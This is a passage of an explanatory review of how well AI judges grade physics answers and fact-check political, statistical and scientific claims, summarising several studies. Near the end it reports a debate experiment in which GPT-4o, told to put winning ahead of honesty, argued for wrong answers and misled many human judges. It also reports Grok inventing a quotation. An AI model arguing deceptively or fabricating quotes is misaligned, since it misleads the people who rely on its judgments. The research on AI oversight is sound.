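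Unanimous mistakes are a particular problem because disagreement among judges is otherwise a good warning sign of error. The spread of the five marks had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the committee's error on the school and textbook questions, but only 0.40 on the exams.

The judges had to reply with only a mark, so the table probably overstates the error of a judge that can write out its calculation. When Yeadon and colleagues let DeepSeek-V3.2 reason step by step first, its blind error fell from 0.185 to 0.108, which took it from the worst of the five judges to nearly the best. But the table may also understate error, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models whose mistakes may be easy to catch. Mistakes by real students or current models may look different, and the researchers treat the agreement they found as an upper limit on what to expect in practice. They did not test the strongest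 models of late 2026 as judges.

### When the supplied solution is wrong

The false-solution test shows that the judges mostly didn't work out the physics for themselves, although it is not a test of closed-book judging. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, they withheld between about 29% and 60% of the marks when the solution was false, compared with 4% to 12% in the other two conditions. On five questions worth several marks each, all five judges gave zero to a completely correct answer because it didn't match the false solution.

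In January 2026, Lee, Hwang and colleagues reported nearly the reverse in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave 13 judges factual questions, each with a reference answer that they had deliberately replaced with a wrong one. The judges were supposed to mark answers by that reference, even if it was wrong. Many used their own knowledge instead and rejected answers that matched the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing.

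Lee and colleagues count a judge as right when it follows a false answer key, whereas Durham counts it as wrong. The judges also behaved differently in the two experiments, and there are several possible explanations.

One factor is how strongly the judge already believes a different answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference answer with a wrong answer that the judge itself had given, its accuracy barely fell. Judges overrode the reference more often when the substituted name was famous, and less often when the question concerned facts that change quickly. A judge already has a belief about who won a famous race, but it has to calculate the force on the floor of a particular pool. The Durham judges had to answer without writing out a calculation, so they may not have had a firm answer of their own to compare with the solution they were given.

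DeepSeek-V3.2's results give this explanation some support. When the model reasoned step by step, its error with false solutions fell from 0.369 to 0.253, but that is still far above its blind error of 0.108 with the same prompting. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which always reasons internally before it replies, had an error of 0.391 with false solutions, slightly worse than the version that wrote no reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that it may have used its reasoning to compare the answer with the solution rather than to work through the physics.

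Another possible explanation is how absurd the answer key is. Durham's false solutions were small edits to correct ones. Lee and colleagues used both plausible wrong answers and random ones, such as giving the name of someone who isn't a goalkeeper as the answer to a question about goalkeepers. On the science questions, GPT-4o lost 22 points with the plausible answers and 48.7 with the random ones. Asking it to reason first widened the gap, with losses of 17.8 and 66.2 points.

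The simplest explanation may be that newer models follow instructions more closely. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before replying lost at most 13.8, while the ordinary version lost up to 49.3. All the Durham judges are newer than GPT-5, and they were told to compare the answer with the solution and be strict. They were also told to credit a correct alternative method, but a different final number doesn't look like one. If instruction-following is the main cause, newer judges will enforce a wrong key, whereas older ones might ignore even a correct one. Neither study gave the same judges false keys for both remembered facts and calculations under the same instructions, which would test this explanation.

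Reference answers are wrong often enough for this to matter. *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compiles problems from physics PhD qualifying exams, with worked solutions. In a later audit, AI agents solved each problem without seeing its reference answers and then compared the results. The audit corrected at least one reference answer in 245 of the 1,034 problems that remain, and a final review removed another 75 as defective.

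### Harder problems

A judge's reliability falls as problems get harder, even when it has the solution. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, by Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), shows this for GPT-4o, a judge that is now old. They wrote or collected 57 problems at five levels, from easy undergraduate work to steps in a research paper. GPT-4o was given the expert solutions and graded ten models' attempts from A to D. Separately, a program checked each final answer numerically.

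The comparison for o3-mini, one of the two strongest models in that test, looks like this:

| Level | Problems GPT-4o could solve itself | o3-mini's attempts that GPT-4o graded A | o3-mini's attempts that passed the numerical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, easy undergraduate | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| 2, undergraduate | 86% | 92% | 100% |
| 3, easy graduate | 25% | 89% | 87% |
| 4, graduate | 9% | 73% | 57% |
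| 5, research | 0% | 65% | 15% |

GPT-4o's grades tracked the truth fairly well up to level 3, even though it could solve only a quarter of the level 3 problems. At level 5 it gave an A to most of o3-mini's attempts, and most of those must have been wrong. The grade also rewarded good reasoning, so some of these high grades may have been deliberately lenient. But Chung and colleagues compared the grades with human ones and found GPT-4o unreliable at levels 4 and 5. It often couldn't tell whether two complicated expressions were equal. Physics answers can seldom be checked by matching their text to an answer key, so a judge may need a good deal of mathematics even when it has the key.

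Judges improved quickly after that. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 judges on checking every step of olympiad mathematics solutions, rather than just the final answer. Like these solutions, a long physics derivation can fail through one unjustified step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent problems, and human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. The experts counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification. By that standard, 42% of the steps were wrong.

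Balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%, was 86.5% for GPT-5, 83.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.2% for GPT-4.1. Strong and weak judges differed almost entirely in how often they caught mistakes. Pandit and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of each judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. Together, the two scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 21% of incorrect steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about 56%, while GPT-4.1 accepted nearly all steps, including about 86% of the incorrect ones.

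Gemini 2.5 Pro had to prove that two polynomials were identical, which requires them to agree everywhere. It showed only that they agreed at a single point and treated that as proof. The human experts caught the mistake, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker judge, accepted the step.

Longer reasoning helped these judges much more than majority voting did. Increasing the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high raised its harmonic mean from 61 to 75. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, majority votes over as many as 16 quick judgments did no better than one quick judgment. That fits the swimming pool example, since a judge that repeats a shallow check mostly repeats its mistakes.

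Judges most easily caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote answers. This is some reason to think that the Durham judges would miss a current model's wrong answers more often than they missed GPT-3.5's.

Current models can solve far more physics problems than earlier ones. In the latest results for *PHYSICS*, GPT-6 Astra answered every part correctly on 90.4% of the 602 test problems without figures, compared with 24.8% for the older Qwen2.5-72B. A judge with GPT-6 Astra's abilities could in principle check most such answers by deriving them itself. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, because their judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, always had the answer key. A model that can solve a problem may also still misjudge answers to it, as GPT-4 did in 2023 with sums it could do. The *PHYSICS* problems are also exam problems, with a definite answer and a known method.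 TPBench's research-level problems were much harder for the models of early 2025, and the best of them solved only 18%.

### Checking a solution without a key

A judge that can't be sure of an answer could accept only answers whose every step it can confirm. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, November 2026) tests this approach with small open-weight models. One model answers a question, and another rewrites the answer as a chain of short steps, each justified by a citation, a computation or something given in the problem. Judges then check the steps separately, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to.

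The main test used 100 graduate-level science questions, each run three times. The answering model's first attempt was right 56.3% of the time. The system certified an answer in only 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those certified answers were right. On a competition mathematics exam, it certified only 19 answers in 90 attempts, and 94.7% of them were right.

Coverage was low mainly because many solutions never reached a judge, not because the judges were cautious. In a separate run of 100 problems, 88 finished, and in 52 of those the system never put the solution into valid form. A simpler method did almost as well on the science questions. The answering model tried each question eight times, generating about the same amount of text as the system, and gave an answer only when enough attempts agreed. At the same 35% coverage, 82.9% of its answers were right, and the difference between the two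 methods is well within the margin of error.

The most telling result is that certified answers were less often right when they relied on added assumptions. A judge could accept a step it had previously rejected by recording an extra convention, such as using units in which the speed of light is 1. The system's certified answers were right 52 times out of 54 when no convention was added, compared with 40 out of 51 when one was needed. The two groups contain different questions, so the conventions may not have caused the errors. But an unstated assumption also misled the Durham judges about the pool.

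A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. Gupta and colleagues had an outside AI auditor read all 105 certified chains without the answer key. It rejected 25 whose final answer was correct, usually because a necessary step had no support. No human checked the auditor, so some of those rejections may be mistakes.

### What code and formal proofs can confirm

Some of this checking can be done by running code, without a language model. Code can check arithmetic, such as whether √(2 × 9.81 × 20) is 19.8, and it can also check a formula if there is a reference formula to compare it with. TPBench required each final answer to be written as a small Python function, ran that function and the expert's on the same inputs, and compared the outputs. This method accepts equivalent formulas that look different, which GPT-4o failed to grade reliably. Matching outputs don't prove that two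 formulas are equal, but a wrong formula is unlikely to match the expert's on a well-chosen set of inputs.

The method works only when a program can evaluate the answer. Chung and colleagues had to leave out problems whose answers contain tensors, derivatives or integrals, or describe a curved spacetime, because such answers can take many equivalent forms. For example, the same spacetime has different formulas in different coordinate systems.

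Computer algebra systems, such as the Python library SymPy, manipulate formulas exactly instead of plugging in numbers. Chung and colleagues describe a task where models had to find the largest real term of an expression when a variable *k* is very small. The terms in *k*² cancel, so the answer is a term in *k*⁴, but o1 and o3-mini mostly assumed that a *k*² term must remain and stopped expanding too early. Models could get the right answer when told to write and run SymPy code for the expression. A general instruction to check every step with SymPy caught a few mistakes in easy problems, but more often it disrupted the models' reasoning and made the results worse. On hard problems, the models struggled to find steps that SymPy could check. These models date from early 2025, and later ones are much better at using tools.

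Formal proof checkers provide the strictest verification. In a language such as Lean, a person or a model writes out a full proof, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the ones before. A persuasive explanation has no effect on the result. But as Gupta and colleagues point out, somebody must still check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In physics, the mistake is often in how the problem was translated into that statement. Lean can verify that if *v*² = 2*gh*, with *g* = 9.81 and *h* = 20, then a positive *v* lies between 19.80 and 19.81. It can also verify that if *v*² = *gh*, with the same values, then a positive *v* lies between 14.00 and 14.01. Both proofs are valid, but neither shows which equation describes a falling stone.

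Deriving *v*² = 2*gh* from the conservation of energy would expose the missing 2. The error in the pool problem is harder to catch this way, because the wrong answer follows correctly from a true law about the weight of water. The mistake is in the interpretation of "total force", and a judge or a person has to read the question to decide what that phrase means.

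## News claims about politics, statistics and recent events

In tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, GPT-4.1 did worse on claims that human fact-checkers had examined than on obscure facts. Fact-checkers pick disputed claims, which often contain some truth. To judge one, a model may have to recall an event, check a figure against the right year, and then decide whether a technically correct statement is misleading.

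### The PolitiFact study

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, the newest from March 2025. They used 6,137 claims from PolitiFact, an American site that has rated politicians' statements and viral posts since 2007. Each model received a claim and the name of who made it. It then either answered that it did not have enough information or chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, or "pants on fire" (for claims both false and ridiculous).

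The main score was macro F1, which gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. For each rating, precision *P* is the share of the judge's uses of that rating that were correct, and recall *R* is the share of the claims deserving that rating that received it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores. A judge that called every claim "false" would be right 31% of the time, because that is PolitiFact's most common rating, but its macro F1 would be only 0.08.

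| Judge (macro F1) | Claim alone | Claim with six fact-check summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

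Without search or summaries, no judge scored above 0.38. GPT-4o chose the right rating 27% of the time, less often than it would have by calling every claim "false", though it could also lose points by declining to answer. Many of these fact-checks had been on the web for years before the models were trained, so they may well have been in the training data, but the models evidently didn't retain most of the ratings.

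Reasoning added little. Three of the four reasoning models beat the ordinary models they were compared with, by an average of 0.06, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than its counterpart. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but did not help Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may have rarely used the search tool.

Summaries of PolitiFact articles made the largest difference. DeVerna and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise about 24,000 of these articles and gave each judge the summaries that best matched the claim. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best setup raised the score from 0.27 to 0.90, with o3-mini as the judge. The paper's highest score was 0.92, from GPT-4o with both search and summaries, but GPT-4o had already scored 0.76 with search alone.

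### Did the summaries give the answer away?

Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict on the claim it described, and 98% of the time the six supplied summaries included a summary of the article about the claim being judged. A judge could therefore score well by finding that summary and copying the verdict. Most of the models could do this, but Llama 3.2 3B often failed even when the verdict was in the summaries.

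DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their experiment doesn't establish the claim about reasoning, because the summaries given to the judges included verdicts, which left little reasoning to do. They could have tested the claim by removing the verdicts and leaving only the evidence, or by comparing the judges with a simple program that copies the rating from the closest summary.

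The web-search results have a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so part of its improvement came from finding the published verdict. Adding search to the summaries also didn't always help. GPT-4o mini scored 0.89 with summaries alone and 0.81 with both.

V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) tried to prevent this kind of leak in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*. They collected web evidence for about 15,000 claims containing numbers or dates from the earlier QuanTemp dataset. They excluded more than 150 fact-checking sites and everything published after the claim, since a fact-checker working at the time could not have read it.

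They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to label the claims true, false or conflicting. Its macro F1 was 0.51 when given only the claim, 0.59 with the collected evidence and 0.63 with the fact-checkers' written justification. GPT-3.5, which they did not train on these claims, scored 0.43 with the collected evidence and 0.53 with the justification. Better evidence raised both models' scores, but by much less than the jump from 0.27 to 0.90. This isn't a direct comparison, because the models are weak and the claims and labels differ from PolitiFact's, but it suggests that having evidence to work from helps a judge much less than having a rating to copy.

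Looking up old verdicts is still useful. According to Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, people keep rewording and recirculating claims that fact-checkers have already debunked. A judge with a good archive could catch many of those. But DeVerna and colleagues searched the archive using PolitiFact's exact wording of each claim, whereas claims repeated in practice are reworded. An archive also contains nothing about new claims.

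### How much of the difficulty is in the labels?

Choosing between six ratings is harder than choosing between true and false, and some of the boundaries are subjective. Even with search and summaries, GPT-4o correctly rated only 64% of "pants on fire" claims, compared with at least 93% of claims in every other category. The retrieval system found the right summary less often for these claims, but GPT-4o probably also rated many of them merely "false", which is hardly an error for most purposes.

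Judges do better when the choices are simpler. Hoes and colleagues, cited by DeVerna and colleagues, reported in 2023 that GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to call them true or false. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) also removed ambiguous claims, testing nine models without a search tool on 5,000 claims in 47 languages that fact-checkers had rated true or false. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o was right on up to 89% of the claims it judged, but the share it judged could fall below 40%. Llama 2 7B judged up to 88% of the claims and was right on only about 60% of those. The reasoning model o1-preview did best overall; it judged 72% of the claims and was right on 84% of those.

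A user who sees only the verdicts would find the small model more helpful because it nearly always answers. The larger of the nine models, all of which are now old, often abstained when a claim was unfamiliar. The coverage of GPT-4o, GPT-4 and three other models was 22% to 28% lower, in relative terms, on claims relevant to the Global South than on claims relevant to the Global North. GPT-4o's accuracy was also 4% lower, but that difference was not statistically significant.

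Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) provides some evidence on newer models, though Lenz runs a fact-checking service and so has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots are unreliable. The study compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search, on 997 claims from Lenz's users. At least one model disagreed with the others on 63% of the claims, but many of these disagreements were between neighbouring ratings such as "true" and "mostly true". One model answered "true" and another "false" on only 3% of the claims. The models were unanimous about half the time when most of them chose "true" or "false", but only 7% of the time when most chose "mixed".

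Lenz had no answer key, so its figures measure how often models disagreed, not how often they were wrong. An earlier version from May 2026, with different models and four ratings, found disagreement on 67% of claims. Neither version let a model answer that it could not verify a claim. Lenz Research rightly argues that such answers are hard to compare between models and leave users without a result. But without that option, a model with no good evidence had to guess, so some of the disagreement may come from guessing.

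### Claims stated as fact and claims stated as opinion

A news claim's wording may also affect the verdict. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) asked five models to label 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages "true", "false" or "no verdict" without evidence. All five were 10 to 19 percentage points less accurate on claims stated as fact than on claims expressed as opinion. GPT-4o scored 65% on the factual claims and 79% on the opinions, and GPT-3.5 scored 58% and 77%.

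GPT-3.5 also sorted the claims, labelling a claim factual if it was presented as a verifiable statement and an opinion if it expressed a belief, evaluation or subjective interpretation. The researchers checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48. Still, GPT-3.5 classed 60% of the claims as opinions, a surprisingly high share given that the researchers had already filtered the collection for verifiability, so many of these "opinions" must contain checkable assertions.

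The gap could come from the framing or from the two groups making different kinds of claim. The subject clearly matters, since GPT-3.5 was wrong on 37% of claims about the economy and the environment but on only 22% of claims about health and pandemics. If more of the economic claims are stated as fact, the subject explains part of the apparent effect of framing.

The researchers also ran a regression on GPT-3.5's verdicts to estimate the effect of each feature while holding constant the others in the model, such as the claim's language, age and original rating. The odds of a correct verdict were 2.7 times as high for opinions as for factual claims, so those other features probably don't fully explain the gap. But a regression can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. For example, "Economy and environment" covers both a remark that the government has wrecked the economy and a figure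 for last quarter's growth to one decimal place, and judging them requires very different knowledge.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of true and false claims. Suppose most of the opinions in the collection are false, because fact-checkers tend to pick out inflammatory posts. A judge that rejected anything that sounded like a rant would then score well on opinions without knowing anything about them. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models rely on tone, formality and plausibility. RoBERTa's results on the QuanTemp claims are consistent with this. Using only the text of the claim, it scored 0.51, whereas always answering "false" would have scored 0.24. The wording and subject of a claim therefore partly predict how fact-checkers will rate it.

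A direct test would word the same assertion as a plain statement and as an angry opinion. "Rents in the city rose by 20% last year" could become "It's a disgrace how this council has let rents run away, up 20% in a year". If the judge's verdicts changed, the framing would be responsible. Saju and colleagues suggest an experiment on framing as future work. Until someone runs one, we can say that judges did worse on claims stated as fact, but we can't safely conclude that stating a claim as fact makes it harder to judge. If these judges do rely heavily on tone, they would find a calm, specific falsehood harder to catch than an angry one.

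### Why statistics are hard

Take a claim that Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, use as an example of a true one: that American unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020, equalling its lowest level for fifty years. Four things have to match before a judge should accept it:

- **The figure.** The rate must be 3.5%, not 3.8%.
- **The date.** A few months later, during the pandemic, the rate was several times higher.
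- **The population.** The official rate counts people who are looking for work as a share of the labour force, not of all adults.
- **The comparison.** The claim says that the rate fell, and that it equalled a fifty-year low.

The evidence printed beside this example puts the rate at 3.5%, unchanged from January. The claim's figure and date match, but "fell" is right only if the claim compares the rate with some month before January. A judge that checks only the number would miss this.

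A closed-book judge has to recall all of these details. It may remember that American unemployment was very low just before the pandemic but not the rate for each month, so 3.5% and 3.8% look equally plausible. Agencies also revise their statistics, so a model may have learned several figures for the same month.

Researchers can test whether numbers are hard in themselves by giving the judge the evidence, so that it doesn't need to recall anything. Aarnes and Setty (2025) did this in *NumPert*, using claims from QuanTemp that came with supporting or contradicting documents. They altered the numbers in true claims to make them false and counted how often each judge noticed. Their 2026 paper repeats the test with GPT-5.4 Pro and also trains small models on altered claims. The table shows the false acceptance rate for each kind of change.

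| Change to a true claim | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rounded figure ("about 1,200" for 1,025) | 6% | 7% | 15% | 4% |
| Range that excludes the true figure | 8% | 7% | 18% | 4% |
| Random figure with the same number of digits | 11% | 10% | 13% | under 1% |
| Wrong figure written in words | 14% | 14% | 30% | 4% |
| Percentage made negative (4% becomes −4%) | 67% | 61% | 73% | 2% |
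| Digits replaced by # signs | 80% | 83% | 91% | 0% |

*NumPert* reports accuracy drops of up to 62% in its abstract, but the largest drops come from the last two rows, which have little to do with ordinary false statistics. Judges often mistook the minus sign for a stray hyphen. When they saw a row of # signs, they filled in the number from the evidence and accepted the completed claim. It is debatable whether "false" is the right verdict on a claim whose number is hidden.

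The first four rows are closer to the claims a news reader sees. GPT-5.4 Pro accepted between 7% and 14% of those false claims when given the correct figure, and was no better overall than GPT-5. Figures written in words may have been the hardest of the four partly because the false figures were close to the correct ones, only 10% too high in the 2025 version.

GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims, and GPT-5 rejected 24%. Some of those rejections may be reasonable, because the researchers had removed the fact-checkers' summaries, and the remaining evidence might not cover the whole claim.

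It isn't always clear whether the numbers in a claim match the evidence. One claim in *NumPert* is that young people took up more than 1 million of more than 2 million work opportunities. The figures in the evidence are 1.1 million and 2.5 million. Aarnes and Setty think the judge should reject this claim, but on an ordinary reading both figures fit it.

Training made the model much better at judging altered claims, but worse at judging unchanged claims against altered evidence. Aarnes and Setty tested this with pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, where the claim stayed the same and a number in the evidence changed. The trained model judged both versions correctly in 54% of pairs, compared with 84% for the same model without the training. For example, it judged that takings of $24.9 million supported the claim that a film "grossed more than $25 million". It had learned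 to check whether two numbers were close, but this claim depended on which was larger. Training on both kinds of example raised the score to 97%.

These judges all had evidence, so their errors come from mishandling numbers, not from missing knowledge. A closed-book judge has both problems. Neither paper tested the altered claims without evidence, so these tests don't show how the two problems combine. Struß and colleagues state that numerical claims are harder for language models than other claims, and that people are more inclined to believe a claim if it contains numbers. But Saju and colleagues found that numbers by themselves made no significant difference in GPT-3.5's closed-book verdicts. Perhaps numbers matter less when the judge doesn't know the facts anyway, or perhaps many of the numbers in that collection had little to do with whether the claim was true.

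### Events after the training cutoff

For a closed-book judge whose training data ends before an election, even a widely reported result is as hard to verify as an obscure fact, though one search would usually find the winner's name.

Saju and colleagues found that three models judged claims from after their knowledge cutoffs more accurately than earlier ones. GPT-3.5, whose cutoff was September 2021, was right on 66% of earlier claims and 80% of later ones. GPT-4o rose from 73% to 80% and Llama 3.1 8B from 63% to 69%, while Llama 3.1 70B stayed at around 55%.

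These models can't have known more about the future than about the past, so something else must explain the improvement. Saju and colleagues suggest that claims published after the cutoff may be about earlier events, that OpenAI may have continued to train its models on newer material, or that the models may have judged the later claims by their style. The improvement may also reflect how the collection was built. Claims up to 2020 come from one dataset and later claims from another, so a comparison across GPT-3.5's cutoff is largely a comparison between two datasets.

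The share of false claims probably matters too. Qazi and colleagues collected 137,393 claims that fact-checkers had rated simply true or false, and 91% were false. If the later claims in the other collection are false about as often, a judge could score very well by answering "false" whenever it didn't recognise something. AI judges tend to reject claims about unfamiliar people when given no evidence, and they may treat unfamiliar events the same way. A judge that always rejected unfamiliar claims would be wrong about most newspaper reports of events after its cutoff, because most of those reports are true. A fair test would use equal numbers of true and false claims about later events and report the two error rates separately.

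Sometimes the judge's answer is out of date. A model trained before a change of government has seen many texts that describe the previous leader as being in office, so it may confidently reject a true claim about the new one. Giving the judge today's date might help it infer that its information is old, but wouldn't show it what had changed.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been testing chatbots on fresh claims since February 2026. Its reporters put a neutrally worded question about each claim to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) just before publishing a fact-check, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. In many cases, several chatbots made the same mistake.

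The chatbots mostly accepted fakes or misidentified real footage. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight was real. Grok and ChatGPT mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

These tests are weaker evidence about closed-book judging of written claims than the number of errors might suggest. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 involved an image or a video. Some of the chatbots cited web pages, so they weren't working only from memory. Full Fact also didn't publish the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate.

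OpenAI objected because Full Fact had used a developer interface instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its public website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when the chatbot could probably find Full Fact's own articles.

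The second round of questions shows that published fact-checks can help chatbots correct their errors, though not always. Every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other errors. But two Gemini models still said that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Grok had at first invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check appeared, it dropped the quotation but said that Mamdani was not the mayor, possibly because it relied on training data from before he took office.

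## Scientific claims on which the evidence or the public is divided

Some scientific claims have no settled answer because the research on them conflicts, so a judge can't resolve them by looking them up as it could an election result, even one from after its training cutoff. Claims with conflicting research are easy to confuse with claims that only the public disputes.

In a public dispute, many people reject something that researchers have established. For example, people argued over whether hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, helps patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Large trials found that it does not, so a judge should call the claim false however many people believe it.

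In a scientific dispute, good studies may disagree, or an effect may appear in one group of patients but not in another. The accurate verdict is then that the evidence conflicts. Climate change involves both public and scientific disputes. The public is divided over whether greenhouse gas emissions are warming the planet, although researchers agree that they are. Researchers still give a range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

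When the public is divided over a claim but the evidence is clear, a language model can learn the answer from many sources. Textbooks, news reports and fact-checks repeat the finding, and even people who reject it usually describe it first. When the evidence itself is divided, the answer is probably harder to learn. Each paper presents evidence for its own result, each news report tends to cover one paper, and only an occasional review compares the results. A model trained on this text may learn one side more strongly and give that side as its verdict. If the judge may answer only "true" or "false", it will be wrong even if it has learned both sides, because the evidence doesn't settle the question.

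### Climate claims are easier than Wikipedia facts

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five open-weight models on three sets of claims, first without evidence and then with it. The sets were 907 claims about the climate from ClimateFEVER and about 4,000 claims each from FEVEROUS and HOVER, which are based on Wikipedia. Many HOVER claims combine facts from several articles. The same models judged all three sets under the same conditions, which makes this a fairer comparison between kinds of claim than most.

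| Judge (accuracy without evidence → with evidence) | ClimateFEVER | FEVEROUS | HOVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% → 80% | 62% → 76% | 55% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% → 79% | 62% → 82% | 53% → 63% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79% → 83% | 61% → 81% | 61% → 63% |
| Qwen3 32B | 82% → 85% | 64% → 82% | 64% → 65% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% → 84% | 62% → 82% | 58% → 63% |

The climate claims were the easiest for every judge to verify without evidence, but the accuracy figures exaggerate the gap. The study's other figures imply that about 72% of the climate claims share one label, so a judge that always gave that label would be as accurate as Llama 3.1 8B. Macro F1 corrects for this, since always giving the more common label would score only about 0.42. The climate claims were still the easiest on that measure, with the five judges scoring 0.71 to 0.78 on them, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 on FEVEROUS and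 0.53 to 0.59 on HOVER.

Llama 3.1 70B gained one point from seeing the evidence on climate claims, compared with 20 points on FEVEROUS. It had evidently already learned most of what the climate evidence contained. It also beat the 8B version by 11 points on climate but did no better on FEVEROUS. Without evidence, it defaulted to rejecting FEVEROUS claims, rejecting 66% of the true ones and accepting only 9% of the false ones. Judges also tended to reject claims about obscure people.

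These results concern only public disputes. Bernardelle and colleagues reduced every label to supported or refuted, so no claim in the test had "disputed" as its correct answer. ClimateFEVER has been public since 2020, and the models may have seen some of its claims and labels in training. The study didn't include the leading closed models.

### The COVID-19 experiment

A judge who knows the consensus on a subject can still misjudge a detailed claim about it, especially when someone argues for the wrong answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with people and then with AI judges.

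The researchers took 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. These included the hydroxychloroquine claim, the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do, and the claim that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. GPT-4o and then the researchers selected claims for which a false version would sound plausible, existing beliefs might sway a judge, and the truth would not change over time.

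The human judges were Americans recruited online. From 650 people who answered a survey, the researchers chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. For each claim, a judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating, read and questioned AI arguments over three rounds, and then gave a new verdict and rating. GPT-4o argued both sides in a debate and one side, picked at random, in a consultancy. Its instructions put winning ahead of complete honesty, and it could cite both reliable articles and misinformation. The judges could not consult the sources themselves.

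| Human judges (accuracy before → after) | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. The difference for sceptics is not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate.

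When a single adviser, or consultant, argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, mainstream judges ended up wrong 60% of the time and sceptics 39%. Consultants who argued for the right answer to a mistaken judge succeeded at similar rates, 78% of the time with mainstream judges and 72% with sceptics. Perhaps people who generally trust scientific authority are easier to mislead with arguments that sound scientific, but a regression across all sessions showed no reliable difference between the groups.

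The two groups also started out almost equally accurate. A person's opinion of vaccines has little to do with whether they know which sex produces more antibodies. The experiment therefore tests detailed questions on a divisive subject more than it tests whether debate can change entrenched beliefs.

The study's main control was consultancy, in which the adviser was right about half the time. Rahman and colleagues also balanced true and false claims across participants, and their regressions allowed for some participants being better judges than others. But they had no group that only thought about the claim again or read a neutral summary of the sources. Consultancy also came first, and the researchers picked 51 of the original 68 participants to judge the debates, based on their thoughtful engagement. These 51 started out about as accurate as the full group, but they had practice and may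 have been better at weighing arguments, so the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy is probably somewhat too large.

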